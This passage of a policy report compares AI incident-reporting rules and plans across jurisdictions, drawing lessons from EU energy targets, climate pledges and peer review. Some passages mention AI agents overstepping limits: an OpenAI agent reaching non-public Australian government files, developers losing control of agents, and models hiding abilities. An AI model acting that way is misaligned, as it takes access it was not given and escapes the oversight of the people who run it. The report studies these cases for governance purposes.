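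Lawyers disagree about whether China's reporting deadlines apply to smaller incidents. Mayer Brown reads them as applying only to incidents rated "relatively major" or above, and Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* also describes a minimum threshold. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes that they apply at every severity. If the hotel had lost 1,000 records, the firms would have given it different advice. Reviewers should record the answer as unknown and ask the Cyberspace Administration.

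All four sets of rules would apply if the model were bigger and someone died. Suppose a model trained with 2×10^26 operations was running equipment in a hospital when its developer lost control of it. A patient died, and the developer discovered this after the danger had passed. The developer would have three days to report the incident in New York, ten in the EU and fifteen in California. A hospital in China would have one hour if it counted as critical infrastructure and four if it didn't.

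These deadlines fit in all six pairs, because a company can meet the shortest one and send its other reports at the same time. All six pairs have a gap in sharing the information across borders, because the rules set deadlines for telling domestic authorities but none for telling a foreign government. California's law lets officials send reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, and doesn't mention other countries. New York's new office can choose to share reports with "other governmental entities". Governments could fill the gap with separate agreements, such as the US–China incident channel, but California's law doesn't require anyone to send its reports there.

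### Thresholds that may move

A model can also cross a threshold after its release. California and New York count the computing power a developer uses to improve a model as well as to train it originally. If the developer of the hotel's model used slightly more than another 5×10^25 operations to improve it, the American rules would begin to apply to a product already on sale. Reviewers therefore have to ask for the current total, not just the figure at release.

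The EU may change its threshold too. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the plans would look more compatible because European and American rules would match, but they would cover less, and no developer would have to report the hotel incident anywhere.

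California's Department of Technology must also review the state's definitions and make recommendations by 1 January 2027, considering the thresholds in international standards and federal law. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governments that revise their rules separately can still end up with different thresholds. If the EU moved up to 10^26 while California moved down to 10^25, they would be as far apart as before.

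### When a warning arrives in time

Three periods decide whether a warning is early enough:

- *r* is the number of days from the developer's discovery of an incident to its report to the home authorities.
- *p* is the number of days those authorities take to pass the warning on to a foreign government.
- *w* is the number of days after discovery by which the foreign government must know if it is to act in time.

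The plans pass the test if

r + p ≤ w

Reviewers can take *r* from the law and *p* from an agreement or a drill, but they have to work out *w* from the other country's plan. For example, if intruders will shut down that country's payment system 10 days after the developer discovers the incident, and the country's emergency team needs 2 days to cut them off, then *w* is 8.

The table applies this to a serious cybersecurity breach that all four sets of rules cover. None of them sets a value for *p*, so the table uses a made-up value of 4 days.

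| Home rules | r | p | r + p | Limit (w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 4 days | 19 days | 8 days | 11 days late |
| European Union | 5 days | 4 days | 9 days | 8 days | 1 day late |
| New York | 3 days | 4 days | 7 days | 8 days | In time |
| China | 5 hours | 4 days | About 4.2 days | 8 days | In time |

For China, *r* includes the hour that the provincial office has to inform the national office of a major incident. All the figures are legal maximums. A developer in California might report on the first day, but another country can't rely on that when making its plan.

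Two of the four fail, and they need different fixes. California's deadline alone is longer than eight days, so officials couldn't solve the problem by acting faster. The state would have to shorten the deadline, or the developer would have to warn the foreign government directly. In the EU, the AI Office would only have to pass the warning on in three days instead of four.

A warning may also travel through a third country. Suppose A tells B within three days of discovery, and B tells C within three days of hearing from A. A and B can both meet their deadlines, but C may not hear until day 6, which is too late if it needs to know by day 5. Reviewers can only find this problem by adding up the deadlines along the whole chain.

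The test starts when an incident is discovered, but an incident may go unnoticed for much longer than any of these deadlines. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of data after the attack on Hugging Face. It informed the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times reports that the company has admitted it should have been much faster.

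These dates mean the warning came between 10 and 40 days after the discovery, and at least 72 days after the breach. Even if OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of discovery, and had done so, Australia would have heard at least a month after the breach. Reviewers should therefore record when each incident happened as well as when it was discovered, and ask how developers look for incidents they haven't noticed. The choice of address also matters, because an email sent to the wrong one may go unread.

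The European Commission has the same problem. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

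"Discovery" can also mean different things. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The EU's deadlines begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, a word the law doesn't define. If a developer receives an automatic alert on day 0, has good reason to suspect its model on day 2 and confirms it on day 7, California's deadline could fall on day 15, 17 or 22. The alert would be the best starting point for a shared indicator, because it would be the hardest for a developer to postpone.

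Earlier notice is not always better, however. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told The Straits Times that some governments want a deep analysis before they are told of an incident, while others want to be told at once. Officials who receive vague alerts every week may stop reading them. A preliminary notice, like the one in the opening example, would satisfy both groups if the analysis followed later. The EU's Code already works this way, with updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. China's rules also require a follow-up report.

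### Promises that wait for each other

Some plans depend on what another government does. A government that worries about falling behind may offer to pause training more powerful models only if its rival does too. Suppose government A promises to pause if government B does, and B promises to pause if A does. There are four possible outcomes: both pause, only A pauses, only B pauses, or neither pauses.

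| A | B | Does A keep its promise? | Does B keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | Yes | Yes |
| Pauses | Continues | Yes | No |
| Continues | Pauses | No | Yes |
| Continues | Continues | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two governments each promise to pause training if the other does. Their plans are compatible because both promises can be kept at once, but that is true whether both governments pause or neither does, so compatibility doesn't show which outcome to expect. If each waits for the other to stop first, training continues and neither has broken its promise. Reviewers who record only that the plans are compatible would miss this important possibility.

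One government could resolve this by pausing first for a limited time. A could promise to pause for 14 days unconditionally, and to continue only if B has joined by then. Once A has paused, B must also pause to keep its own promise, so the two can no longer both keep their promises without pausing. If B breaks its promise, A loses two weeks of training. If that is too much, both governments could send signed commitments to a third party, which would announce a common starting date once it had both, so that neither would have to pause alone.

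Both solutions need a shared definition of "pause". If A stops large training runs but keeps releasing models it has already trained, and B watches only for new releases, B will see no pause and carry on. B also needs a way to check whether A has stopped. Otherwise A could keep training in secret, or B could wrongly suspect A of doing so.

With three countries, the wording of the promise matters. Each country could offer to pause if both of the others pause, or if either does.

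| Number of countries that pause | "If both of the others pause" | "If either of the others pauses" |
|---|---|---|
| None | All keep their promises | All keep their promises |
| One | All keep their promises | Two break their promises |
| Two | One breaks its promise | One breaks its promise |
| Three | All keep their promises | All keep their promises |

If three countries each promise to pause when "either" of the others does, a single country's pause obliges the other two to follow. If the promise says "both", two countries have to pause before the third must. Governments will probably prefer "both", because it protects them from having to stop while a rival continues, but it makes a pause harder to start. A large AI power would also hesitate to let a country with no frontier developer trigger its pause, so it could name the countries that count. Reviewers should copy such conditions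 word for word into the template, since a summary like "will pause if others do" could mean "either" or "both".

### Differences worth keeping

Reviewers will find hundreds of differences between plans, most of them harmless. For example, California has companies send incident reports to an emergency office, while New York has them send reports to a financial regulator. Filling in two forms costs the companies money, but both governments get what they need, and a foreign hospital is unaffected. To check whether a difference matters, reviewers can ask what each country would lose if the other kept its rule. If neither would lose anything its plan depends on, reviewers should mark a fit and leave the difference alone.

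Some differences are useful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, called American states "laboratories of democracy" at the panel in Washington, because they can try out different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He thinks a three-year ban on new state rules would be too long for a technology that changes so quickly. Schruers wants one national standard, because differing rules and definitions burden companies that operate across the country, especially small ones. Both can be right about different rules. Deadlines can vary without much trouble for companies, but fifty definitions of an AI product would leave a company unsure which laws apply to it.

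Governments can learn from an experiment only if they can compare the results. The laws in California and New York make it hard to tell whether a report after three days, as New York requires, is more useful than one after fifteen, as California requires, or whether the shorter deadline leads to more mistakes. California's first yearly report on incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, and both will contain anonymised totals. The laws don't require the states to publish how long each report took or how often a developer had to correct one. The largest developers will also fall under both laws. If they send California the same report they have already prepared for New York, those reports won't show the effect of a fifteen-day deadline.

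If a government says its rule differs from other countries' because it is running an experiment, reviewers could ask what it expects to learn, which figures it will publish and when it will decide whether to keep the rule. A government that can't answer may still have a good reason for the rule, but it shouldn't call the rule an experiment. The rule also shouldn't put people in other countries at risk while the results come in. For example, two countries can try different incident report forms without harming anyone else, but if one stops requiring reports, its neighbours lose the warnings those reports would have given them.

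Differences between plans can also help, because one government may catch what the others miss. The EU's lower threshold is the only reason any AI regulator would hear about the hotel's agent from its developer. If all the governments had agreed on 10^26, they would all have missed it. The other governments benefit only if the AI Office tells them what it has learned, so governments depend more on sharing information when their coverage differs more.

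Governments could keep such variety and still guarantee one another a minimum. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are considering something similar for American states. The version they introduced in July 2026 would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and openness about risks. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress has passed neither version.

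A minimum of this kind requires reviewers to judge which law is stronger. One country might require reports within 3 days for models above 10^26 operations, and another within 15 days for models above 10^25. The first law is faster and the second covers more models, so neither is stronger overall. Reviewers would do better to set separate minimums for the models covered, the incidents that count, and the deadlines for sending the first notice and passing it on. In this example, the first country would have to cover smaller models and the second would have to shorten its deadline, but each could keep the rest of its law.

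## Adding up the plans and closing a shortfall

Even if reviewers fix every late warning and conflicting rule, the plans together may still do too little. The EU's energy and climate plans and the climate pledges under the Paris Agreement both have a procedure for adding up what governments promise and comparing the total with a common goal. The EU also has a formula for how much renewable energy each country should contribute.

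### From draft to final plan in the EU

The EU has a binding target for the share of its energy that should come from renewable sources by 2030. For 2020, each member state also had its own binding target. Governments dropped the national targets for 2030, and according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, the system of national plans was meant to fill the gap. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the rules for that system.

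Each government writes a ten-year plan in a common template. It has to forecast its results with the measures it has already adopted, and again with those it is still only planning, so readers can see how much of a target depends on laws that don't exist yet. The plan then goes through five steps:

1. The government sends a draft to the European Commission, the EU's executive, a year before the final plan is due.
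2. The Commission adds up the drafts. If they fall short of the renewables target, it must send recommendations to the countries whose contributions it considers too low. For other goals, it may do so.
3. The government takes "due account" of the recommendations or publishes its reasons for not following them.
4. The Commission adds up the final plans. If the total is still too low, it has to propose measures for the whole EU.
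5. Every two years, the Commission checks each country's progress and can make new recommendations.

If a government sends no draft, the Commission assumes a contribution for it, so the total still covers every country. Governments have completed the cycle once, with final plans due at the end of 2019, and then updated those plans in a second round. The next full drafts are due in January 2028.

### Calculating one country's contribution

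When the drafts fall short, the Commission needs some way to decide who should do more. For renewables it uses a formula with five parts:

share in 2030 = 2020 target + flat part + wealth part + potential part + interconnection part

The last four parts of the European Union's formula divide up the increase that the EU needs. Its target was 20% for 2020 and originally 32% for 2030, an increase of 12 percentage points. The flat part supplies 30% of the increase, so every country adds 3.6 points. The wealth part supplies another 30%, and richer countries add more. The potential part also supplies 30%, and countries add more if an energy model shows more room for growth there. The remaining 10% depends on how well power lines connect a country to its neighbours. For wealth and interconnection, no country counts as more than one and a half times the EU average.

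Luxembourg's 2020 target was 11%, and its 2030 share in the energy model was only 12%. The calculation below assumes that Luxembourg reaches the upper limit on both wealth and interconnection.

| Part | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 target | | 11.0 |
| Flat | 30% of 12 | 3.6 |
| Wealth | 3.6 × 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Potential | 30% of (12 − 11) | 0.3 |
| Interconnection | 1.2 × 1.5 | 1.8 |
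| Total | | 22.1 |

The result matches the 22% given in the European Commission's *United in delivering the Energy Union and Climate Action* (2019). Luxembourg's wealth adds far more to its share than its potential does. The country can also pay for projects elsewhere and count some of the energy they produce, so the share may be less harsh than it seems for a small country with little room for wind farms.

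The weights are a political compromise, and different weights would give different shares, as with the indexes of AI policy. But governments agreed on them before the Commission assessed any drafts, so the Commission couldn't choose them to suit a particular country. The formula also adjusts when the goal changes. After the EU raised its 2030 target to 42.5%, the flat part rose from 3.6 to 6.75 points and Luxembourg's share rose to 37%.

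### What the plans added up to

Of the 28 countries then in the EU, 11 submitted first drafts that matched or exceeded the formula. Another 14 were below it, and three had not confirmed a contribution. The Commission calculated that if the other 17 countries contributed their formula shares, the EU would reach 33%, one percentage point more than it needed.

The drafts on energy efficiency were harder to add up. Germany and Britain gave no figures, and the Commission also had to estimate part of Slovenia's. These three countries used about 30% of the EU's energy, so the estimated shortfall was uncertain by a factor of three, ranging from 26 to 85 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe) against a target of 956 Mtoe.

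The final plans closed the gap for renewables but not for energy efficiency. *Study on 2030 Renewable Energy and Energy Efficiency Targets* (Resch, Liebmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Commission expected renewables to reach 33.1% to 33.7%, above the 32% target, but energy savings to reach only 29.4% to 29.7%, below the 32.5% target. Having a formula, which efficiency lacked, may have helped renewables, but wind and solar power were also becoming much cheaper.

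A country's plan can improve faster than its energy system, as Ireland's did. In its first draft, Ireland proposed getting between 15.8% and 27.7% of its energy from renewables, below the 31% given by the formula. It raised the figure to 34.1% in its final plan, which the European Commission judged sufficient. But in 2021 renewables supplied only 12.5% of Ireland's energy, less than its binding target for 2020.

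In the second round, governments had to update their plans to meet the higher target. The European Commission's *EU wide assessment of the draft updated National Energy and Climate Plans* (2023) found that only seven of the 27 countries matched or exceeded their formula shares, and 15 were at least four percentage points below. The contributions, weighted by each country's planned energy use, come to about 39%.

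| | Target for 2030 | Drafts, 2023 | Final plans, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | At least 42.5% | About 39% | About 41% |
| Energy that users consume | 763 Mtoe | 51 Mtoe too high | 31 Mtoe too high |
| All energy, including losses in power stations | 992.5 Mtoe | 75 Mtoe too high | 47 Mtoe too high |

The figures for the 2025 gaps come from Agence Europe's *Assessment of national energy and climate plans*. The final plans closed more than half of the gap on renewables and nearly 40% of the gaps on energy use. Bulgaria, for example, raised its contribution from 29.9% to almost 35%, above its formula share of 33%, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide assessment of the final updated national energy and climate plans* (2025).

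The Council of the European Union (2025), which represents the governments, credits the Commission's recommendations with the improvement. That probably gives them too much credit, because some of the gap in the drafts came from figures that countries hadn't yet updated. Five countries had sent drafts without updating their renewables figures, and four of them had already said they would do so in the final plan. Belgium, Estonia and Poland still hadn't submitted final plans by the end of April 2025, ten months after the deadline.

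A country's size matters more to the total than how far it is below its formula share. If France had raised its draft contribution from 33% to the formula's 44%, the EU's share would have risen by about 1.4 percentage points. Malta's draft contribution was further below the formula, at 11.5% against 28%, but closing that gap would have added less than 0.02 points.

Analysts disagree about whether the EU will reach its target. Ecologic Institute (2026), a research organisation, finds that only about half the countries project enough progress to meet their own contributions, but that those exceeding theirs almost offset the shortfall, so the EU might just reach 42.5%. According to Antena 3's *La Bruxelles se pregătește schimbarea strategiei pentru energia regenerabilă după 2030*, a draft Commission paper puts the national plans at about 41% and warns that even this could be difficult at the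 current pace. Renewables supplied 26.2% of the energy users consumed in 2025, so the share would have to grow by about three points a year.

### What happened to countries that stayed below

A country that stays below the share the formula gives it breaks no rule, because the target binds the EU as a whole. The Commission can send recommendations, publish the gap and propose new EU laws. After the 2025 assessment, the Commission was to consider whether further measures were needed, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU-wide assessment of the final national energy and climate plans* (2025).

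Countries face more pressure once they fall behind their own plans. By 2025, each should have achieved 43% of the increase it promised for 2020 to 2030 in its share of energy from renewables. If the EU as a whole also misses its 43% milestone, the countries that missed theirs have a year to add measures, such as more support for renewable heating or a voluntary payment into an EU fund for new projects. With a 2030 target of 42.5%, the EU's milestone for 2025 is a 29.7% share, well above the 26.2% it seems to have reached.

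But each country's milestones depend on what it promised, so a country that promises less has lower milestones to meet. Slovakia had a 2020 target of 14%. Its 2023 draft offered 23% for 2030, which gives a milestone of about 18% for 2025. If it had offered its formula share of 35%, the milestone would have been 23%. Reviewers who check only whether governments keep their promises would therefore reward governments that promise less.

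The EU has since tightened its energy efficiency rules. A country can calculate its contribution as it likes, but its planned energy use can't exceed the result of an efficiency formula by more than 2.5% (European Union, 2024). In the 2023 drafts, 21 of the 27 figures for energy that users consume were over that limit, although a few figures came from older plans.

CAN Europe (2026), a network of environmental groups, wants national contributions to become binding. EREF (2026), which represents the renewables industry, argues that without binding national targets the plans are the Commission's best enforcement tool. In its draft paper, the Commission seems reluctant to add new obligations, partly because companies and other groups it consulted said the main problem was that countries don't carry out the existing rules. Ireland is one example that supports that view. It has a legally binding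 target to cut emissions from transport, buildings and farming by 42% by 2030, but its plan projected a cut of only 25.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's energy and climate plan far from sufficient, EU Commission finds* (2025).

### Adding up pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has almost 200 parties. Its goal is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each government decides what to pledge and submits it as a nationally determined contribution. No body can order a government to do more.

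Because the pledges differ so much, governments agreed in 2018 on the information that must come with them:

- the starting point, such as a base year and the emissions in that year
- the period the pledge covers
- the gases and parts of the economy it includes
- how the government prepared it
- the assumptions and methods for counting emissions
- why the government considers it fair and ambitious
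- how it contributes to the common goal

The choice of base year alone can greatly change the emissions a pledge allows. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 140 million in 2005. A 30% cut from the 1990 level would leave 70 million tonnes, while the same cut from the 2005 level would leave 98 million.

The UN's climate secretariat adds up countries' climate pledges in a synthesis report. For the October 2025 edition, only 64 countries had submitted new pledges in time, and they produced about 30% of the world's emissions. Together they would cut their emissions by about 17% between 2019 and 2035, but this total is a poor guide to emissions in the rest of the world.

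The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report*, published a week later, also counted targets that governments had only announced and older pledges. If governments kept all of them, world emissions in 2035 would be about 15% below the 2019 level. Emissions would have to fall by about 35% to limit warming to 2°C and by about 55% to limit it to 1.5°C. Warming this century would reach 2.3°C to 2.5°C with the pledges and 2.8°C with existing policies. The estimate for the pledges still included the United States, which left the agreement in January 2026.

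The previous year's estimate for the pledges was 2.6°C to 2.8°C, but about a tenth of a degree of the improvement since then came from changes in method. The G20's reviewers had the same problem when their baseline changed between estimates. Reviewers who want to show progress should recalculate the old total with the new method.

Every five years, governments also hold a global stocktake to assess their collective progress. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023, and the next is due in 2028. Governments are supposed to take the results into account in their next pledges, but the stocktake doesn't grade individual countries or assign them shares of the gap.

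Countries have never agreed on how to divide emissions cuts. In the invented example below, three countries must together cut emissions by 90 million tonnes, and each chooses the rule that gives it the smallest cut.

| Country | Equal cuts | Cuts by wealth | Cuts by past emissions | What it pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Y | 30 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Z | 30 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
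| Total | 90 | 90 | 90 | 65 |

Each rule is defensible and would reach the goal if all three countries followed it. But the pledges fall 25 million tonnes short, even though each government can honestly explain why its own pledge is fair. The EU's formula avoids such a shortfall by combining several rules with fixed weights. EU members could agree on a formula more easily because they already share laws and a budget.

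### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

Emission cuts can be added up because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Contributions to many other shared goals can't be added up this way. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each landowner builds one section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so the height of that section determines how well the whole island is protected. He contrasted this with several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit is enough.

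If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, the three kinds of goal are:

- **Total effort:** result = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- **Weakest link:** result = the smallest of *x*₁ to *x*ₙ
- **Best effort:** result = the largest of *x*₁ to *x*ₙ

Suppose reviewers score four countries from 0 to 10 on AI safety. The goal requires a total of at least 24 if it depends on total effort, a lowest score of at least 5 if it depends on the weakest link, and a highest score of at least 8 if it depends on the best effort. Between the draft and final plans, country K moves experts from its own research to help country N.

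| Plans | K | L | M | N | Total | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 24, enough | 2, too low | 9, enough |
| Final | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 24, enough | 5, enough | 7, too low |

K's decision doesn't change the total, but it solves the problem if the goal depends on the weakest country and creates one if the goal depends on the strongest. Reviewers therefore have to decide which countries a goal depends on before they add up any scores.

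Frontier AI safety includes tasks of all three kinds. Testing capacity depends mostly on total effort, since two institutes can examine more models than one. So does finding and repairing flaws in widely used software before AI agents exploit them.

Protecting model weights is closer to a weakest-link task. If two countries host copies of the same model, a thief needs to steal only one, so excellent security in one country does little good if the other has none. Safeguards against misuse have a similar problem, because a criminal can try another model if the first refuses. But a country with no dangerous model can't leak one, however poor its security, so reviewers should look for the lowest score only among countries with sufficiently capable models.

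Research can be a best-effort task. If one institute finds a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding an ability, every other institute can use it, but only if the first institute shares the method. It may hesitate to do so if the details would also help developers or attackers get around the test.

Some tasks depend on countries' efforts in more than one way. Finding AI incidents depends on total effort, since more people looking will find more of them. But when a warning passes through several countries, one country that fails to forward it can make the others' work useless.

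The kind of task also affects governments' incentives. On total-effort tasks, each government can hope that others will do the work. On best-effort tasks, small countries may leave research to Britain's well-funded institute and have nothing to fall back on if its budget shrinks. On weakest-link tasks, a rich country may gain more by helping a poorer one than by further improving its own defences. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asks that countries in all regions have access to expertise, which makes most sense for weakest-link tasks.

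### Candidates for a common AI goal

Governments have not agreed on a goal for AI comparable to the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement. Temperature is a single quantity that scientists can measure, and they know roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. Frontier AI could cause several unrelated kinds of harm, from a biological weapon to the loss of control over an agent, and nobody can calculate how much a new law reduces any of them. The temperature limit was also a political choice about how much damage to accept, which governments have not yet made for AI.

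One candidate is a maximum level of risk. A government could set a limit on deaths or economic damage for its whole country, as Stelling and colleagues suggest for companies. The main objection is that estimates of the chance of an unprecedented disaster are little more than informed guesses. The risks allowed to individual companies also add up. If ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 1,000. Governments would have to set a total and divide it, and could end up arguing about fair shares, as they have in the climate talks.

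Another candidate is a list of things that AI must never do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Red lines avoid the argument about shares because they are the same for everyone. But governments would need to agree on exactly where each line lies. Reviewers would also need to measure a model's abilities well before it reaches a line to know how close it is to crossing it.

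The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, has proposed an international limit on the scale of AI training. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, and large data centres are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time. It would also be a weakest-link goal, because a single country that ignored it could build the model the others had agreed not to build.

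A more modest goal, in line with the Call for Control, would be for independent evaluators to test every frontier model before release. Reviewers could calculate the share of models tested each year to see how far the plans fall short. The share has the usual weaknesses of a process indicator, and it leaves out models that developers use only internally. Meeting this goal would be much weaker evidence of safety than staying within a risk limit, but governments could start measuring progress towards it now.

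Countries could also divide up a shortfall in testing much as the EU does with renewables. Suppose developers plan to release 30 frontier models next year and each model needs 200 days of expert work, for a total of 6,000 days. If three countries have offered 4,800 days, they could split half of the missing 1,200 equally and the other half in proportion to the number of frontier developers in each country.

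| Country | Frontier developers | Equal part | Developer part | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

C has no developer but contributes because its people use the models. Its 200 days count only if its experts get enough access to test A's and B's models properly, so reviewers would have to confirm that access before adding the days to the total.

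## Who reviews, how governments are questioned, and what follows

When reviewers find a late warning or a shortage of testing days, somebody has to ask a government to change its plan. Governments often do this through peer review, in which states examine another state's policies with help from a secretariat, a permanent staff that collects documents and drafts findings. Pagani's *Peer Review* describes the ultimate goal as helping the reviewed state improve its policies and comply with agreed standards.

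Four existing procedures show what an AI review would have to decide:

| | OECD aid reviews | WTO trade policy reviews | Convention on Nuclear Safety | EU economic surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Officials from two other members, with OECD staff | World Trade Organization staff, then all members | Other countries in the same group | European Commission staff, then ministers |
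| Starting point | Self-assessment | One report by the government and one by the staff | National report | Scoreboard of indicators |
| Result | Recommendations | Closing remarks by the chair | Good practices and challenges for each country | Recommendations |
| How often | Every four to six years | Every three, five or seven years for most members | Every three years | Every year |
| Penalty | None | None | None | Possible fines for euro countries |

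### Appointing the reviewers

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee consists of governments that give foreign aid, and its secretariat chooses two of them to review a third. Under the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023), each of the two sends senior officials with at least ten years' experience and pays their costs. Where possible, the secretariat picks countries of similar size to the one under review. A country shouldn't review the same member twice in a row.

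*Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?* (Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg, 2022) used 516 aid reviews between 1962 and 2020 to test whether governments can get friendly examiners by lobbying. A country's strategic or ideological allies were no more likely than others to examine it, but governments did have some influence over which aid-receiving countries the examiners visited. The reviewed government proposes at least three countries and the team chooses among them, so a government with three good programmes and seven poor ones could offer only the good ones. In an AI review, a regulator could likewise offer only the incidents it had handled best. Reviewers should ask for a list of every incident and pick the cases themselves.

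States are less even-handed in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, where they comment on one another's human rights records. Iannantuoni and colleagues cite research showing that states criticise their strategic partners less. By contrast, a researcher interviewed in UChicago News' *When does shaming work* explains that leaders condemn rivals whether or not they care about the rule in question, because the criticism gives them an advantage.

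Both biases would be strong in an AI review that included the United States and China. One warning sign would be allies and rivals giving different answers to the same factual question. If five allies of a country all report that its incident channel works and five other states all say it doesn't, the answers probably reflect alliances more than the channel. But leaving allies out would be a mistake, because in the UN reviews governments accepted criticism from partners more often than nearly identical criticism from other states. A team could include one ally, one rival and one country that is neither, and all three would have to sign the same answer or explain why they disagree.

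Professional auditors could do the reviews instead of diplomats. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, sent 12 auditors from 10 countries to the United States for two weeks, according to AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure*. Such auditors can be blunt, even about Canada, where ICAO has its headquarters. Travel Industry Today's *POOR MARKS FOR FLIGHT SAFETY* reports that a confidential draft gave the country 64 out of 100, down from more than 95% in 2005, though changes in the audit may explain some of the fall. For frontier AI, most people with the necessary skills work for developers or national institutes, so a secretariat would have to borrow them and publish their employers' names.

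### Written questions

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each country reports on how it fulfils its obligations, and the other parties send it written questions before they meet. WTO members also question one another in writing. Written questions give a government time to find the official who knows the answer, and they make it hard to hide that it has skipped one.

The wording matters as much as it did on the first Hiroshima form. If reviewers ask a government whether it cooperates with foreign partners on AI incidents, it will answer yes. In the opening example, these questions would have exposed the 45-day delay:

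- When did the developer discover each serious incident of the past two years, and when did your regulator hear of it?
- When did you first inform a foreign government?
- Which law or procedure stops you from informing it sooner?

Reviewers could publish how many questions a government answered with the requested date, figure or document, as well as how many it replied to. Otherwise, a government could look cooperative by sending long replies that avoid the questions. For example, if a government replied to all 60 questions but gave the requested information in only 24 replies, its response rate would be 100% even though it had answered only 40% of the questions.

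The reviewers also need to hear from people outside the government. OECD teams meet parliamentarians, national auditors and civil society groups, and ask the country's partners for their own assessments. The campaign group Accountability Counsel found that another OECD review, of the offices that handle complaints about multinational companies, did this badly. Its *NCP Peer Review Project Interim Findings and Recommendations* (2017) reports that nobody had told participants how the reviewers would use their answers, and that the reviewers sometimes heard from only one side of a complaint. An AI review would rely on developers' employees and outside evaluators. Someone who wants to report that a regulator ignored a warning needs to know beforehand whether the government will see their name.

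### The meeting

Members of the OECD's aid committee receive the draft report three weeks before they meet for half a day in Paris. The two examining countries present the report and lead the questioning, and the reviewed government replies. If the government disagrees with a recommendation, it has to object in the meeting. The OECD wants the other members to hear objections so that only those they find legitimate lead to changes. A government may drop a weak objection if it would be embarrassed to defend it in front of the others.

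WTO members discuss a country's trade policies over two sessions, and a member appointed as discussant opens the debate. The parties to the nuclear convention divide into groups that each include countries with many reactors and countries with few or none. Their debates are confidential under the treaty. A regulator can therefore admit a weakness without press coverage, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked a difficult question.

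For AI, reviewers could discuss dangerous test results in a closed session and reporting deadlines in an open one. The open session would fail if the speakers mostly congratulated each other. A chair could prevent some of that by starting with the incompatibilities reviewers found between national plans and asking both governments in each pair how they would fix them. In a normal peer review only one country has to answer, but here both would, because a problem such as a late warning involves two countries.

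### Agreeing on the text and publishing it

Governments often weaken findings at this stage. Suppose the draft reads, "Country A should send foreign governments a preliminary notice within two days of an incident," and after a day of editing it reads, "Country A could consider further strengthening international cooperation." Reviewers in the next round can't check whether Country A has carried out the second version.

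How much a government can weaken a review of itself depends on who has to approve the text. The OECD's aid reviewers hold an editing session with the reviewed government straight after the meeting. The committee then approves the result in writing, and members have three days to propose changes. The OECD is stricter in its reviews of how countries fight the bribery of foreign officials. In those reviews, a working group that OECD delegates attend consults on the draft and adopts the report, and the country under review can't block it.

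The WTO avoids the problem by making no agreed recommendations. Parties to the nuclear convention must agree unanimously on the summary of their meetings, which makes it hard to single out any country. They had the same difficulty when they tried to change the treaty after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Switzerland proposed a binding duty to bring older reactors closer to new safety standards, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

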